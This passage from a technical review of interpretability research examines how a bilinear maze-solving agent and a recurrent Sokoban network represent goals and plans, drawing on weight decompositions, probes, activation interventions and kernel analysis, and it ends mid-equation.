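Each output of a shallow image classifier stands for a known class, so the weights provide meaningful directions. Pearce and colleagues decomposed the weights of a handwritten digit classifier for each digit and found eigenvectors that look like pen strokes. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal top stroke in different positions.

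They also tried a published puzzle in which a network labels images of digits by a secret rule. They trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and they could read the rule from its eigenvector: compare each image with one particular image of a 1. Earlier solvers of the original puzzle had needed the dataset and a hint. This is a strong case of weight reading, helped by the known meanings of the network's inputs and outputs. The inputs are pixels, so an eigenvector can be drawn as a picture.

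A layer in the middle of a maze solver has no such labels for its inputs or outputs. One could work backward from the actions, using each layer's eigenvectors as the output directions for the layer before. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) describes this procedure, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers. Bimpala also contains max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood. Which activation is largest depends on the maze, and Oozeer and colleagues did not extend the decomposition to pooling.

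### Finding the cheese with a probe

Oozeer and colleagues took the direction for the cheese from a linear probe. They recorded activations in 2,000 mazes with cheese at one square and 2,000 without cheese, and trained probes to tell them apart. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks, which add a convolution's result to its input, were about 99% accurate. Probes on the convolution's result alone did much worse, with F1 scores (which combine missed cheese and false alarms) between 0 and 69%. This suggests that information about the cheese mostly passes through the network by being copied forward.

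The probe scored highly, but it only had to distinguish cheese at one square from no cheese at all, so its accuracy doesn't show that it could distinguish cheese at that square from cheese elsewhere.

A linear probe has one weight for each channel at each location, whereas u needs one number per channel. Oozeer and colleagues therefore arranged the probe's weights, W, in a table with a row for each channel and a column for each location, and applied singular value decomposition:

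W = σ₁s₁r₁ᵀ + σ₂s₂r₂ᵀ + …

Each s is a pattern across channels, each r is a pattern across locations, and σ gives the size of the component. The largest component's channel pattern, s₁, served as the output direction for the bilinear layer before the probe. This component explains 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it takes 16 components to explain 90%, so an analysis of s₁ alone leaves most of that variance unexplained.

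Many eigenfilters contribute to this direction. Oozeer and colleagues ran the top positive one and the top negative one on pairs of mazes with and without cheese. The positive filter responds to several patterns, but most strongly to the cheese. The negative filter subtracts much of the response to the other patterns and leaves the response to the cheese, so together the two filters detect cheese.

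The derivation shows how the layer produces the signal that the probe detects, but not that the agent uses that signal to reach the cheese. The paper nevertheless presents the derivation as showing that the probe is causally relevant. One could test whether the agent uses the signal by deleting the eigenfilters that feed s₁ and seeing whether the agent still goes to the cheese, but the paper reports no such experiment.

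### Actions and ablations

The network's outputs include a score for each action, so its weights can be decomposed toward the actions without a probe. Oozeer and colleagues did this for the last fully connected layers and found many non-negligible eigenvalues, with one large positive eigenvalue standing out. When they kept only the top eigenvector for each action, the agent still solved nearly 100% of the mazes.

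This is the paper's best evidence from weights about how the agent acts. The eigenvectors and their ranking come from the weights, and a weight intervention confirms that the top ones are enough to solve mazes. However, Oozeer and colleagues do not say what pattern each of these eigenvectors detects. An agent can also change some of its moves and still reach the cheese, so the success rate doesn't show that the smaller eigenvectors have no effect.

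The ablations of the convolutional layers used 20 mazes with a limit of 200 steps each. Oozeer and colleagues decomposed each output channel separately and kept only its top eigenfilters:

| Eigenfilters kept per channel | Last convolutional layer only | All convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solves the mazes, but takes more steps | Fails |
| One | Not described separately | Solves the mazes, with some wrong moves |
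| Two | Full performance | Full performance |

The result in the bottom row follows from the algebra, so it doesn't show that the trained network is simple. A single channel's matrix Bᵢ is built from only two lists of weights, Uᵢ and Vᵢ, so it can have at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the training. Keeping two eigenfilters per channel therefore removes nothing, as in the example above, where the channel's two eigenvectors reproduced its output exactly. The paper notes that this result reveals nothing more detailed than that the positive and negative filters must work together.

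The same fact weakens another comparison, between single channels and the probe's direction. Almost any mixture of many channels would have many eigenvalues, as the probe's direction does, while a single channel has just two. Oozeer and colleagues take this difference as a sign that single channels are a less informative basis, but comparing the probe's direction with random mixtures would be fairer.

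The other rows show that the agent can solve mazes without its last bilinear convolution, presumably because the residual connection carries earlier activations past it. The agent also keeps much of its ability with one filter per channel. But with only 20 mazes, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence).

### What the weights show about cheese

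Using only the weights file, a researcher could compute Q for any direction, list its eigenfilters, and know that the list describes that layer's output exactly at every square of every maze. The researcher would still need the probe to claim that a direction has to do with cheese. Once the probe has supplied that direction, the researcher can identify from the weights which filters contribute to it. The claim that one filter responds most strongly to cheese while another removes the rest also needs the example mazes, because it describes the filters' activity on those mazes.

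Oozeer and colleagues report "significant challenges" in interpreting the filters without data, and found that looking at the inputs that most strongly activated an eigenvector was usually uninformative too. Their method still improves on an ordinary probe because it breaks the probe's signal into parts that the weights compute. The work on the original agent's 11 cheese channels did not include this step.

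### Later work

There appears to be no later study of the bilinear maze agent, and the same line of research has moved to language models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) describes how to read the geometry of a language model's features "from weights alone". Those weights belong to an autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the language model's activations, so they already depend on the data used to produce those activations.

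Goworek and colleagues found that the language models that named games from raw weights relied mostly on the first layer. In that layer, the weights for squares where a kind of object never appeared keep their small initial values, so the layer roughly maps where the objects were during training.

Goworek and colleagues trained one network on Whac-A-Mole so briefly that it used only six of the nine holes, and GPT-6 Astra identified exactly those six. To collect a mole, the agent has to stand on it and choose the action that normally does nothing. With a fully trained network, Astra named the game but reported that the agent collected moles just by stepping on them.

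*Same Fix, Different Weights* removed the map by using Atari agents whose input is 128 bytes of console memory instead of a board. Claude Opus 5.5 still named three of the four games, getting 14 of 20 attempts right, but it could have drawn on published lists of which byte holds which object's position. In both studies the meaning of the inputs was known or could be looked up. The inputs to a layer inside Bimpala are unlabelled channels, so the probe had to provide their meaning.

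## The Sokoban network: thinking time and probes for plans

While the maze studies mostly concerned what an agent heads for, the Sokoban studies concern whether a network plans its moves. The Sokoban studies also began with behavior and probes, years before anyone analyzed the network's kernels.

### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free, but boxes can't be pulled. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and a box against a long wall can only slide along it. A single push can make the level unsolvable, even if it brings a box closer to a target, so it helps to plan how every box will reach a target before pushing any. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with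 memory that grows polynomially with the size of the puzzle.

The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an 8 × 8 area. The agent gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network and named its architecture Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory, the cell state, and learned gates that control what enters the memory, what stays and what the rest of the network receives. In a convolutional LSTM, the memory consists of channels, and kernels compute the updates. DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers, with 32 channels each, and runs the whole stack three times, called ticks, before every move. The last layer's output feeds into the first layer at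 the next tick, so the network has nine layers of computation in sequence for each move. Every layer also receives the encoded board and a summary of activity across the whole grid. After the last tick, fully connected layers compute the action probabilities and an estimate of future reward.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, later trained and released a version with 1,285,125 weights. A version with a single recurrent layer has 987,525, so each of the two added layers contributes about 149,000. Roughly two thirds of the weights are therefore outside the recurrent layers, mostly in the fully connected layers.

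Guez and colleagues trained the DRC with model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the agent neither a simulator of the game nor a search procedure, so if the DRC plans, it learned to do so in training. Agents such as MuZero instead run a hand-coded search algorithm over an explicit model of the game.

### Planning as a property of behavior

Many definitions of planning require an agent to consider future situations using a model. Guez and colleagues objected that such a definition might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They took a "behaviourist" approach instead and looked for three properties that a planner should have: generalizing to new situations, learning from little data, and doing better with more time to think. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, define an optimizer by its internal algorithm.

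DRC(3,3) did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large residual network without memory and at most 84% for the architectures built specially for planning. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for the smaller DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. DRC(3,3)'s performance dropped by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, although it had trained on levels with four.

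Generalization and data efficiency are weak evidence of planning in a network like this one. It applies the same kernels at every square, so what it learns in one part of the board carries over to the rest, whether or not it plans. Its high success rate is also weak evidence, because the memoryless network's was nearly as high.

The test of thinking time is more informative. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running on the same picture. With this extra time, the DRC networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels, while an LSTM without convolutions did not improve. The medium set suits the test because Guez and colleagues had built it from levels that a DRC(1,1) failed in ten attempts when they erased its memory at every step. They built a hard set in a similar way, from levels that a trained DRC(3,3) failed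 to solve.

### Thinking steps and pacing

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) for two billion steps. It solves 99.3% of the unfiltered test levels and 76.6% of the medium ones, compared with 97.9% and 59.4% for a residual network with more than twice as many weights. They also confirmed that extra thinking time helps. Six thinking steps at the start raised the DRC's success rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, though performance fell slightly beyond 16 steps.

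Thinking time seems to help mostly by preventing hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, the agent without thinking time put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one of these levels, it moved one box a square to the right, then blocked a second box while trying to deliver a third. With thinking time, it delivered the third box first and left room for the second. In another level, however, thinking time led the agent to a slower solution with needless backtracking.

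The agent also gains computing time by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps, when a wrong push can do the most damage. If the cycles serve to gain computing time, the agent should need fewer of them when it is given thinking steps at the start. Six such steps did remove about 75% of the early cycles. The team also stopped the agent just as it was about to begin a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more.

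They also trained networks that could choose to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, but the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still hardly changed. This is good evidence that most pacing is a way of waiting that training has rewarded, though it doesn't show what the network computes while it waits. In the accompanying blog post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) described their analysis as black-box and the details of the internal planning process as still mysterious.

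A network could benefit from extra time without planning. A 3-by-3 kernel passes information only one square, so nine layers carry it about nine squares per move, apart from the summary of the whole board. Suppose the network had learned a rule for marking squares from which a box can no longer reach any target. In a level with winding corridors, it might have to apply the rule many times before the marks were right. Such a network would make fewer early mistakes after a pause and would gain from pacing, but never represent a sequence of moves. More generally, the extra ticks might just make the network deeper and let it compute better features of the current position. Heuristics that take several steps to compute can therefore explain the behavioral results too, and distinguishing them from planning requires examining the network's internals.

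### Two questions about every square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the activations of another DRC(3,3), which they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and if these sequences influence what it does. This definition still requires evaluation, but not an explicit model.

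They guessed that a convolutional network would store a plan square by square, and defined two concepts, each of which labels every square up, down, left, right or never.

- **Agent approach direction** is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Suppose a box is two squares to the left of a target and the agent is going to push it there. The box push direction is then "right" for the box's square and the next one, and "never" for the target, where the box will stay. After the first push, the label of the square the box has left changes to "never", unless another box will pass through it later. The labels describe what the agent does later, so the researchers can assign them only after the episode ends.

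The probes are very simple. For each label k, a probe computes a score from the 32 cell-state activations g at one square of one layer:

score for label k = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the label with the highest score. With 32 activations and five labels, it has 160 weights, which are the same for every square. Bush and colleagues also tried probes that take the surrounding 3 × 3 patch as input. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares are labeled "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the unweighted average of the five labels' F1 scores.

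For comparison, they trained the same kinds of probe on the picture of the board. The probes on the cell state did far better, in all three layers and for both concepts. Letting the probes see nine squares instead of one helped the comparison probes a lot but hardly helped those on the cell state. So the network has already gathered information from elsewhere on the board and stored the prediction for each square at that square. A probe with 160 weights that sees a single square has little chance of solving the puzzle itself, which answers the usual worry that the probe, rather than the network, computed the answer.

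### How the predictions form

The predictions for a whole board can be drawn as arrows, which tend to join into paths from boxes to targets. The predictions often contain mistakes, especially about how the agent will walk between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network first plans the boxes' routes and then adds the agent's movements where it needs them.

To see whether these plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes. This gave the network 15 extra ticks, and they applied the probes after each one. The probes' scores rose over the 15 ticks, which they describe as the plan improving. A higher score means only that the probes' predictions better match what the agent later does, so an agent that faithfully carried out a poor plan would also score well. Still, the result shows that the network settles on future moves during the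 pause, as the planning hypothesis predicts.

In the pictures from one level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor to a target, which would block the agent from reaching another box and its target. A few ticks later, the arrows show the first box taking a longer route. In another level, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target. The upper box can reach only that target, and the lower box's arrows then switch to a different one. Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the network evaluates its plans.

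The researchers also tested the network on levels unlike any in training. Paths between boxes and targets still appeared in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels with the agent removed. In some of those levels, the arrows vanished again after many steps, which nobody has explained. When they added a wall across an obvious route partway through a level, the arrows shifted to another route.

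Over the first 50 million training steps, the probes' scores rose with the number of extra levels the network solved when given time to think. Bush and colleagues read this as evidence that the network uses these representations to plan. The correlation is strong, but many things improve together early in training, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments that changed the activations.

### Redirecting the agent

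If the network acts on these predictions, changing them should change its route. To make it represent label k at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own list of weights for that label to the cell state there:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. The routes were for the agent to walk in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route, until the agent took it. The intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

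| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects are large, and pictures of the plans after an intervention show arrows along the new route, so the interventions seem to have done more than push the agent off course. But the random vectors also did surprisingly well in most columns. Their results for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five sets of vectors, so some random disturbances of the short route must divert the agent quite often. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of just 25 designs.

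### A plan about 50 steps long

Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes on their own network and tested them on the hard levels, where greedy play fails. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. In their definition, a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract it from the network's activations, and if changing those activations changes the actions as the simple model predicts.

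Their best probe predicts the direction in which a box will move from each square, using 192 activations per square from all three layers. It has an F1 score of 86.4%, and it correctly predicts at least 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happen. Some of these predictions are easier because a box in a corridor can move only along it. But the probe must also predict which squares the boxes will cross, and the median solution to a training level takes only 30 steps.

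On hard levels, the same probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at comparable moments outside cycles, so the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them, though some of this difference may be because a poor plan has more room for improvement.

For the causal test, Taufeeque and colleagues devised a more precise edit than adding a fixed vector. If p is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction and h is the list of activations, the edited activations are:

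h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

The edit raises the probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value α with the smallest possible change to the activations, and does nothing if the score is already high enough. The intervention also sets the scores of the other labels to zero. Across 24,000 cases from ordinary difficult levels, the box moved in the chosen direction 49.3% of the time. The equivalent edit to the agent's own direction worked in 7.1% of cases.

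The team noticed that the box edit tended to fail when the new direction would get the box stuck, for example by pushing it against a wall when its target was elsewhere. They also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and found that it was 82.5% of the time. This figure gives little support to their explanation, because three independent attempts that each succeeded 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in about 87% of cases, whatever caused the failures.

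Bush and colleagues redirected the agent's own movements almost every time, which seems to conflict with what Taufeeque and colleagues found, but the two tests were very different. Bush and colleagues changed many squares, kept most of the changes in place, and used levels where the agent had a free choice of path. Taufeeque and colleagues changed a single square in levels where the boxes largely determine where the agent must go. They also found that the agent usually returned to a better plan as soon as they stopped intervening. Both results fit the idea that the boxes' routes come first and the agent's movements follow from them.

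Another experiment in the paper located much of this ability in the recurrent layers. The fully connected layers accept only boards of the original size, so the team replaced them with probes that read the next action at each square, and combined their outputs. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 × 10 in both dimensions, with no retraining of the recurrent layers. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15, but failed on larger ones no matter how much thinking time it had. The kernels of the recurrent layers are therefore the natural place to look for the mechanism that extends a plan across a larger board.

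### Search in the pictures

Bush and colleagues say the network's algorithm resembles parallelized bidirectional search. In their pictures, some paths grow forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two meet, and several paths can grow during the same tick. This method would be efficient, which would help explain how the DRC rivals agents with built-in search.

This description is based on reading activations by eye. Bush and colleagues show five examples each of forward, backward and parallel growth, all from levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, and they call the analysis qualitative. The pictures can also mislead, because the probe draws an arrow as soon as a direction scores higher than "never". If the network worked out a whole route at once but its representation strengthened first at the squares near the box, the arrows would appear in the same order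 as if each step had produced the next. The interventions are evidence that the network uses the finished arrows, but Bush and colleagues did not test whether an arrow at one square causes the arrow at the next. Tracing that connection required examining the kernels that carry activity between squares, which Taufeeque and colleagues later did.

The researchers also disagreed about whether the network searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not do this. Like Bush and colleagues, they saw plans change, but they found no sign that the network held several plans at once or gave each one a value. One probe could predict the network's overall estimate of future reward almost perfectly from the whole board, but they thought it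 was probably just counting the squares the agent would step on. The number of thinking steps a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it.

These failures don't rule out a kind of search that the probes weren't built to detect, as Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge. When a picture shows one route replacing another, the network may have compared the two, or it may have repaired a single plan using local rules. Neither study's probes could distinguish these processes, and the difference matters for whether the network is a mesa-optimizer.

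### AI agents repeat the investigation

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) used this research to test AI systems. Chung also co-wrote the study by Bush and colleagues. The AI agents received a trained Sokoban network, the game, and the question of whether such a network forms internal plans and how these guide its behavior. They had no web access and did not receive the original findings. Six agents at a time, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, chose their own experiments and read each other's papers in a shared environment called Station. Another AI agent then combined their results into a long report.

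Du and Chung divided the findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items before the runs. Four were about probes, four about how plans form, and three about interventions. Across three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 items, or 75.8%. It did best on the items about probes. The agents generally found concepts similar to the original two, but had more trouble using them to steer the network or explain how it built its plans. They did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

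GPT-5.5 graded the reports, counting an item only if the report stated the same finding, gave specific evidence for it and did not contradict it elsewhere. To check the grading, one of the original paper's authors judged six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 items. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six reports came from rival systems that recovered very little, and graders can easily agree that a finding is missing.

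Memory alone can't explain Station's score, though the models may have seen the original paper in training, since it had been public for about a year when the newest of them appeared. The rival systems used the same models and recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the items, often because they had chosen unsuitable things to probe for at the start. Station used a supervising agent to hold the others to their research plans and regularly prompted them to reconsider the value of their work. Without these two features, its score fell to 57.9%, with a marked loss among the interventions.

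The score measures how much of one paper the agents reproduced, and nearly all of that paper's evidence comes from reading and changing activations. The agents had the whole network, so they could also study the weights. They missed the item on bidirectional planning, and evidence from the kernels would have counted toward it.

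## The Sokoban network: planning steps read from its weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out whether a planned move at one square produces the planned move at the next. In *Interpreting learned search*, they examined the kernels that carry activity between squares, using the same DRC(3,3) network that FAR.AI had trained for the study of pacing. They presented a revised version of the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

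Each of the network's three recurrent layers passes on a hidden state of 32 channels, making 96 channels in all. A layer computes its new hidden state from its own previous one and that of the layer before it, using four gates that each have their own kernels. This gives 24,576 kernels between hidden-state channels, with nine weights each. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program. Reading these kernels without knowing what the channels stand for would be like reading such instructions without knowing what any variable holds, so the team began with the activations.

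### Naming the channels

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by eye, guessed what each one tracked, and then tested the guesses. They could name 75.

| Group | What the channel marks | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will later move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The same for the agent | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
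| Next action, local | The agent's next move, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, everywhere | The agent's next move, copied to every square | 4 |
| Entity | Targets and, in some channels, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Nothing the team could name | 21 |

The 59 path channels are the box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels. If a "push right" channel is active at a box's square and at the next two squares to the right, the plan is to push that box three squares. A researcher can see this without training a probe, although some channels mark a planned move with a negative value.

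The network needs both short-term and long-term path channels because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will go right and the second down, the "down" move is stored in a long-term channel. While the short-term "right" channel is active at that square, it suppresses one of the gates of the short-term "down" channel, which keeps that channel off. Once the first box has moved, the gate opens and the long-term signal reaches the short-term "down" channel. The team inferred this by averaging each channel's contribution to the gates before and after the first move. Each contribution is the product of weights and activations, so the evidence doesn't come from the weights alone. The long-term activity faded after the first move for every direction except up.

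Short-term box channels predict the next 10 steps of box movement with an AUC above 95%. The AUC is the chance that a channel marks a random square where the move will happen more strongly than a random square where it won't. Adding the long-term channels keeps the AUC about as high for predictions up to 50 steps ahead. Some of this accuracy may be easy to achieve, since a board has many squares that no box ever crosses.

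Some labels are less certain than others. In its notes, the team describes one combined channel as "unclear" and adds that one of the channel's squares seems to track time or expected reward. Another combined channel carries a bit of "push down", "agent down" and "push up", with different signs. To check the labels, the team tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 simple features, five describing the current board and 12 describing future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined channels. For unlabeled channels it averaged 40.2%, only a little lower than for combined channels.

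With only the five board features, the correlation was below 20% for every channel. This supports the view that the channels track future moves and not just the present position. The result is hard to reconcile with the entity channels, though, because the board features include targets. Taufeeque and colleagues regard all these correlations as lower bounds, because yes-or-no features cannot describe a plan that strengthens gradually or an alternative that the network later drops.

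The same regression also gave each channel's offset from the board, which the kernels don't show by themselves. In many channels, the value for a square appears one or two squares away from it. To find the offset, the team shifted the features by up to two squares in each direction and kept the shift that fit best. Without this correction, a kernel that moves a plan to the right could appear to leave the plan in place.

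### Testing the labels

In the first test, the team replaced the activations of chosen channels at each step with those the network would have computed from the previous picture alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still take part in the current computation but lost any information they had built up over earlier moves.

When the team did this to the 59 path channels, the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels reduced the rate by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, the team also did it to a random 37 of the 59 path channels, which reduced the rate by 41.3%. Most of what the network needs to remember from one move to the next is therefore in the path channels. This doesn't show that the labels are right, because the same channels could be important for some other reason.

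The team tested the channel labels by using them to choose activation edits that should change the agent's action. They tried this on 10,000 moves and counted how often they could divert the agent to any of the alternative actions. The probe scores in the table come from a 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues.

| Edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, everywhere | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
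| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The next-action channels sit just before the output, so their near-perfect scores are expected if the labels are right. The agent-movement channels score lower because they affect the move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the team did not filter out box-pushing moves.

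Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also puts weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent results support this well, but for boxes the difference is under four percentage points, with margins of 2.1 and 2.5 points, and the two studies used different sets of moves. The box probe seems to have identified nearly the same representation as the channel labels, in a less convenient form.

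### Multiplying out the encoder

The first weights to read are those that bring in the picture of the board. An encoder processes the picture with two convolutions, each with 4-by-4 kernels, and has no nonlinear functions. Each gate then applies a 3-by-3 kernel to the result. Since all three steps are linear, they can be multiplied together into one:

G ∗ (E₂ ∗ (E₁ ∗ x)) = (G ∗ E₂ ∗ E₁) ∗ x

Here x is the picture, E₁ and E₂ are the encoder's kernels, and G is the gate's. (The encoder's biases only add a constant, apart from effects at the edge.) In one dimension, suppose that the first step computes yₛ = xₛ + 2xₛ₊₁ and the second computes zₛ = yₛ − yₛ₊₁. Substituting the first into the second gives:

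zₛ = xₛ + xₛ₊₁ − 2xₛ₊₂

Two kernels of width 2 combine into one of width 3. In the same way, two kernels of width 4 combine into one of width 7, and combining that with a kernel of width 3 gives one of width 9. The result is a 9-by-9 kernel for each of the picture's three color components, and these kernels connect the picture directly to one gate of one channel.

Multiplying the steps also removes an ambiguity. Remixing the encoder's channels in any reversible way, and adjusting the next kernels to undo it, would not change what the network computes. The encoder's separate kernels therefore need not mean anything by themselves, but the product of the steps is the same after any such remixing.

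The product is also easy to draw, because the colors have known meanings: the agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red. Many of the kernels detect the agent or a target, and some respond when it is a few squares away in a particular direction. The kernels that lead to path channels start pieces of a plan at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Since a 9-by-9 kernel covers four squares on every side, it can mark several squares of a route at once. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, both were visible by the second of the three ticks before the first move.

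The encoder kernels also help remove completed moves from the plan. Many of the kernels that detect the agent or a box have the opposite sign to the plan in the channel they feed, so when the agent or a box reaches a new square, they subtract the step just completed.

This is close to weight reading in the strict sense. With only the weights file and a note about the colors, a reader could work out that a target three squares to the right raises a certain gate. The reader would still need the channel's label to know that this begins a plan to push a box right.

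### Kernels that extend a plan

Once part of a plan exists, the kernels between path channels lengthen it. Linear plan-extension kernels continue it in the same direction. In the "push right" channel, such a kernel passes activity to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box. It also passes activity to the left, which extends a route backward from a target, because a box pushed right to the target must first cross the squares on the target's left. Turn plan-extension kernels connect channels for perpendicular directions, such as "push down" and "push right", so a route can bend.

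A made-up example shows how this works. Take a corridor of four floor squares, with a box on square 1 and a wall on square 5, and a single "push right" channel. Let the middle row of its kernel be (1, 0, 2) and the other two rows be zero. At every floor square s:

new value at s = (value at s − 1) + 2 × (value at s + 1)

Values are clipped to the range from −1 to 1. The encoder supplies a constant 1 at the box in place of the missing left-hand neighbor. The wall square stays at zero until the plan reaches it, then stays at −1.

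| Update | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The plan grows by one square per update for three updates and reaches the wall at the fourth. At the fifth, square 4 receives 1 from its left and 2 × (−1) from its right, for a total of −1. The same kernel that extended the plan then carries the negative value back toward the box. If square 3 had an opening below it, a downward route could take over once "push right" turned negative there. If square 5 were a target that held +1 instead, positive values would spread back from it and meet those coming from the box.

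The real network is faster than the example, because its three layers can together advance a plan by up to three squares per tick.

The row (1, 0, 2) is enough to show that this channel passes values, positive or negative, in both directions along every row of every board. The kernels provide a connection, missing from the pictures of Bush and colleagues, through which one planned step can produce the next.

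Other kernels connect the boxes' routes to the agent's moves. The channel for the agent moving down copies the one for pushing a box down, shifted up by one square because the agent must stand there to push. The agent-movement channels then extend their own paths through kernels of the same type. These kernels fit the order that Bush and colleagues suspected, in which the boxes' routes come first and the agent's walking comes afterward.

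The last stage picks out a single move from the agent's whole path. The local next-action channels do this partly by subtracting box-movement activity from agent-movement activity, with extra input at the square where the agent stands. A pooling operation then copies the strongest value to the whole board, and the fully connected layers turn it into an action. The team based this account on both the kernels and the gates' activity in an example position. The 98.9% and 99.7% scores confirm that these channels control the move.

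### Choosing between two directions

If a box could go either down or right, the short-term channels for both directions may be active at its square. The team found that the kernels between short-term channels for different directions tend to be negative at the same square, while each channel reinforces itself. They call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

Suppose the "down" value at the box is 0.6, the "right" value is 0.5, and at each step each channel multiplies its own value by 1.5 and subtracts half of the other's. The values become 0.65 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.35, then 0.95 and 0.15. The gap doubles each time, so a small initial advantage soon determines which direction is chosen. Without the subtraction, both values would grow.

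Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes, down-then-right and right-then-down. The values for "down" and "right" at the box started out similar, but within about two moves "down" had suppressed "right". In the averaged kernels, "down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly than "right" does, which explains how the tie was broken. When the team set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

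This intervention on the weights gave the result predicted from the kernels. The team saw the effect in the channel activations of a level designed to show it, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often the mechanism decides the agent's route in ordinary play. Long-term channels are exempt from the competition, which lets the network keep a later plan for a square while it carries out an earlier one.

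### Stopping and turning back

The extension kernels would carry a plan through walls if nothing stopped them, and what stops them is harder to read from weights. It depends on how a layer's gates combine. Taufeeque and colleagues simplify the calculation for each channel at each square to:

h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j)

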